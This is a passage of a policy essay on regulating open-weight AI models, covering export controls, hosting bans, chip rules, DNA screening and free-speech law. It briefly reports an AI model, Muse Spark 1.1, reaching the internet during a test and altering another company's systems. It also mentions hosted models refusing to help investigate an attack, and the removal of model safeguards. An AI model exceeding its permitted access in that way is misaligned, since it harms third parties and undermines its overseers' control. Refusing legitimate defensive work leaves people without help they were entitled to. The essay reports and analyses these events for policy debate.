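They may also have the fewest alternatives. A large bank can negotiate access or pay experts, whereas a volunteer may be the sole maintainer of a program the bank depends on. Researchers who study how models work internally have a different problem, since many of their experiments need the weights, which hosted access doesn't provide.

Axios reports that Z.ai started a programme in which maintainers of open-source software can have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. This gives maintainers many of the defensive benefits without access to the weights, so a developer could run such a programme even if it never published them. However, the programme doesn't let maintainers investigate an attack on their own systems, which Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help.

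Developers could admit more of these people by accepting a record of responsibly reported flaws instead of an employer's name. Someone would still have to check each record by hand, and newcomers to the field wouldn't have one.

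## Government controls on release, hosting and computing power

Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but governments can also impose such limits. They can intervene before a developer publishes the weights, regulate the platforms and cloud companies that distribute and run models, control access to the chips used for training, or step in when someone tries to do harm. Acting early can prevent more kinds of misuse, but it usually also keeps the model from more lawful users.

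| Point of action | What a state can stop | What it can't stop | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publication by developers in its own territory | Publication abroad, and use of models already out | Everyone loses the model or waits for it |
| Hosting platforms and clouds | Easy downloads and hosted use within its reach | Private copies, foreign sites and file sharing | Businesses lose access first, because they obey |
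| Chips and rented computing power | Some training of large new models, or at least its speed | Small-scale fine-tuning and use of finished models | Higher costs, customer checks, fewer suppliers |
| The harmful act | Some attacks, whichever model helped | Attacks that need no controlled material | Some checks and delays, but people keep the model |

### Before release

A government has the most power over a model while only its developer has the weights. At that stage it can require tests, delay release or forbid it. The United States has so far used little of this power on open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not to restrict the models yet.

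The export rule that the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025 took a similar approach. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but excluded published weights. As *The open weight paradox* points out, this left most open-source development outside the controls. It also created an incentive to publish weights, because a company might have needed a licence to send them to one foreign customer but not to release them publicly.

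The exclusion was deliberate, because US export law generally does not restrict published information. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, since controlling those would have achieved very little. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

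The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls. The exemption for open weights is plausible but unconfirmed, because the administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, considered it unclear which models the review covers.

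MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense, citing Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, the model reached the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version. That version could misbehave in the same way, so the plan to publish its weights doesn't justify testing it less.

Reviewing a model before its open release would protect most users from accidents, because most users never remove the safeguards. A common objection is that some people will remove them anyway. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, but this is only partly convincing because the host of a closed model has some chance of noticing. A review could also measure what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but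 it would protect the public from deliberate misuse only if a bad result could stop the release.

Mandatory controls would burden lawful users more. The national-security law site Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. It adds that the controls would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

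### China's proposed export controls

China could limit open releases more effectively than any other country, since its companies publish most of the capable open-weight models. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that it didn't regard them as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster reads this as a tension that the government has not yet resolved.

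Reuters reported that month that the Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to its October story *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The table combines details from the AsiaOne story, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) and *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026).

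| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Ban |
| Agents for defence or critical information infrastructure | Ban |
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities | Restriction |
| Exports of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Foreign use through an API, website or app | Not covered |
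| Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Not covered |

The Chinese draft and the American measures restrict nearly opposite things. The American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off foreign users of a hosted model. China would supervise transfers of the technology but not restrict hosted access. The Chinese approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a host can still monitor its foreign users, but nobody can monitor how a model is used once its files have been transferred. Misuse is probably not the only motive, though. The commerce ministry gave several reasons for the proposal, including national security and misuse such as software that writes and modifies malware by itself.

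A model's size is a crude test of how dangerous it is. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could stay below a size threshold by publishing a slightly smaller model or distilling a large one. The separate test for world-leading capabilities could cover some of these smaller models, depending on how officials interpret it.

Companies have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day of the proposal. Within a week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use these companies' models, so the registrations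 mainly show that a company can complete the new procedure. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the same account stressed that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would control.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Open releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the proposal. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so.

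Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. If so, the policy could change quickly after one serious attack using a Chinese model.

### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

Once a model is public, a government can still act against the companies that distribute it or run it for others. MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model would therefore be enforceable. People usually get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would push the model into the illegal markets where stolen credit cards are sold, which ordinary companies avoid.

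The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks only legitimate American companies and researchers would lose access, because attackers abroad would still download the model. The files would not be hard to find, since Alibaba runs its own model platform, ModelScope, and Mistral has released models through file-sharing links.

How well a ban works depends on what it is meant to prevent. It would work quite well at preventing a company's agent from accidentally breaking into another network, because the company has no reason to evade the ban. It would work much less well against criminals. Suppose 10,000 people use a model through American platforms, 10 of them are planning serious attacks, and a ban takes the model away from 9,500 lawful users and 4 attackers. That is about 2,400 lawful users for each attacker. The ban could still be worthwhile if the attacks would kill people, but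 probably not if the 4 attackers can switch to a model that is almost as good.

A government can also ask hosts to look for abuse without banning anything. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but recognises that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop misuse. This applies to anyone who serves an open-weight model to customers. Monitoring by hosts takes only some privacy from lawful users, but it doesn't help when someone runs a model on a private machine.

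In July, American officials threatened the developers instead. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that the Treasury Secretary said sanctions and the Entity List were both possible. Companies need a licence to supply controlled American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Being listed makes it harder for a developer to buy chips, but doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has since published some of the most capable open-weight models.

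### Chips and rented computing power

Controls on chips can't affect a finished model much, because fine-tuning and running it take far less computing power than training, but they can delay the training of the next one. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that chips are one of these, because good controls delay and degrade China's ability to train leading models and give the United States time to deploy its own.

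Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) counters that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek, since developers can also make their algorithms more efficient. These views are partly compatible. Chinese developers have kept publishing, but their best models still trail the best American ones, and Reuters credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

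Chip controls could delay Chinese models, and they may also have encouraged developers to release them openly. Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve their users while training the next model. If a company publishes its weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, so the company needs fewer chips to serve them.

Chinese developers have avoided some of the limits by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between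 its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely.

Suppose each new Moonshot model trails the best closed model by three months when it comes out, and closed models improve steadily. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. With a release every twelve months, it grows from three to fifteen and averages nine:

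average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

Defenders would gain three months on average, but only if no other developer published a better model in the meantime. The rule might slow DeepSeek and Z.ai too, but it wouldn't slow Mistral or Amazon.

The controls behind this delay also burden lawful users. Data-centre operators outside China have to find out who their customers are, and Chinese companies with no connection to dangerous models may lose capacity. An August 2026 article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation across so many countries.

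### Controls on the harmful act

Some controls work regardless of which model a person used, because they apply to a step needed to cause the harm. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence will usually order the DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, check who the customer is and why they want it. It can refuse the order even if the customer learned what to buy from an uncensored model on a private machine.

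Screening of DNA orders has gaps. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but not every supplier does. A customer can also divide an order among several companies, and some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA themselves. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of toxins could get past screening software. Updated versions of the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. In the United States, a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for replacing it.

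Customer checks burden lawful users much less than blocking a model would. A scientist working on a dangerous pathogen would have to wait for a check, but most other customers would hardly notice it. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay, favours this kind of layered approach, in which each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. It compares AI with driving, where governments set separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve them. It proposes blocking releases only in rare cases.

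Hacking doesn't require a purchase comparable to a DNA order, so governments have to rely more on better security and on the police. Uren describes the pursuit of Scattered Spider, a hacking group that the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. Police can evidently catch skilled hackers without restrictions on models, but these sentences came almost two years after the attack and couldn't undo the damage. Some members were also teenagers, whom the threat of prison does little to deter.

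### The dispute of July 2026

On 24 July, while officials were threatening action against Chinese developers, American technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights open questions* counted 77 signatories early on. The list has since passed 250 and includes Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Masnick (2026) reports on the blog Techdirt that Nvidia put the letter together and that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late.

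Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July. The company says it opposes a ban on open-weight models. Masnick, a fierce critic, argues that Anthropic nevertheless wants to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic later removed GLM-5.3's refusals, which supports its concern about safeguards but doesn't settle what a government should do.

Companies on both sides have commercial interests, so the arguments should be judged on their merits. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Techdirt quotes reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter rules would make Anthropic and OpenAI permanent market leaders, and that several of these companies make open models or sell hardware to people who use them.

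The signatories' best argument is that if a few companies control all the advanced models, they can set the price, and one failure can affect everyone who depends on them. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June gives this argument some support. Open weights let a university or a small business build on an advanced model without training one, and let customers keep their data and the improvements they make. However, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that technology giants can also use openness to entrench their own power. A company that gives away a model may still profit from the chips and cloud services that people need to run it.

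Openness also lets outside researchers examine a model, find weaknesses and develop safeguards without permission. The signatories add that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can be stolen and outsiders may not notice when they fail. This is a good argument for giving researchers the weights, but a weaker one for giving them to everyone. Still, any system of approved access would leave out some capable people.

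The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. The newsletter writer thezvi replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need better models than attackers have, because with equal access attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. That is right for a large software company with early access to the best closed model. But a hospital or volunteer programmer without such access may only ever have an open model, and would be worse off without it.

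Dependence on foreign models is another concern. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which the company profits from everything else customers have to buy to go with the product. If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign users would keep their existing copies, but these would become less useful as rival models improved.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections tied to demonstrated harm. That rule is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but a government that waits for proof of serious harm from open weights will get it when it can no longer withdraw the model. A government that acts on every imaginable harm could block almost any model, and this would also be hard to reverse, because developers may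 lose investors and users may move to foreign models and stay with them. The dispute is largely about how much evidence of danger a government should need before release, and neither side has offered a clear figure.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and courts would have to decide whether weights are speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption source code, because programmers use such code to express ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again.

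Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because people use source code to communicate with each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expression and therefore a form of "pure speech". On that view, a law restricting them would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answer isn't really a message from one person to another, though it accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

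A court could treat a model as speech and still uphold limits on its release. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because of what the program did. By the same reasoning, a limit on models that can carry out cyberattacks would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a limit on models that express certain political opinions.

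Licensing raises an extra difficulty because it stops publication in advance, which American courts call prior restraint and rarely allow. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not courts decide that weights are protected. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove that the film was unprotected. Similar rules for models would prevent officials from blocking a release by leaving an application unanswered.

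Chinese companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign information, and American platforms have First Amendment rights too. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, mainly because of the data it collected on Americans. That reasoning fits a Chinese chatbot much better than a downloaded model, which can run without sending any data to China. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

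### When limits only move release elsewhere

Opponents of national limits argue that developers in other countries will publish models anyway. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that broad restrictions can push activity into other jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models go. This objection holds when a foreign developer has an equally good model and is willing to publish it, and people in the restricting country can still get it.

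All three conditions currently hold for most American open-weight models. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing models weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. The objection does not apply to a model that nobody else can match. American developers have the strongest models, so if any of them wanted to publish one, a rule against it could delay the model's spread by months.

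The delay from a Chinese limit is possible to estimate. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 91 days behind the best closed models on 1 December, and Amazon's Ergo, released that day, was 175 days behind. Suppose that China had blocked every Chinese model better than Ergo, and that no other country had a better open model:

175 − 91 = 84 days

China acting alone could therefore have set back the best open-weight models by about 12 weeks. The delay would be shorter if another non-Chinese model were better than Ergo, or if foreign companies responded to the gap by publishing more. A 12-week delay would be useful for patching software but wouldn't prevent the capability from spreading.

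Limits can also influence foreign developers who want to sell in the restricting country. MacCarthy proposes making safety tests a condition of access to the American market for all models, open and closed. This could influence a company like Moonshot, which earns money from hosts and customers abroad, but it would have less effect on a developer that publishes for prestige.

American officials have often assumed that they shouldn't regulate AI because China won't. A July 2026 article in Lawfare called this a fallacy, and the October proposal supports that view. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. In September they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. MacCarthy cites their existing police cooperation against child-abuse networks and online scams as evidence that they can work together where their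 interests are clear and narrow.

An agreement on open weights would have to specify which capabilities would delay a model's release and who tests for them. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public, so testing a Chinese model before release is possible. The agreement would also have to cover modified and distilled versions, or a developer could publish a dangerous model under another name. Hugging Face and ModelScope would both need to remove models that failed the tests. France would probably have to join because Mistral is based there, as would any other country whose companies came close to building models with the specified capabilities.

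American companies already keep their strongest models closed, so they would lose little from a joint limit, which would also weaken their cheapest competitors. Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways of winning foreign users, so China would probably want something in return, such as more chips, easier access to the American market or early use of American models for defence. The November chip rule makes a concession on chips less likely.
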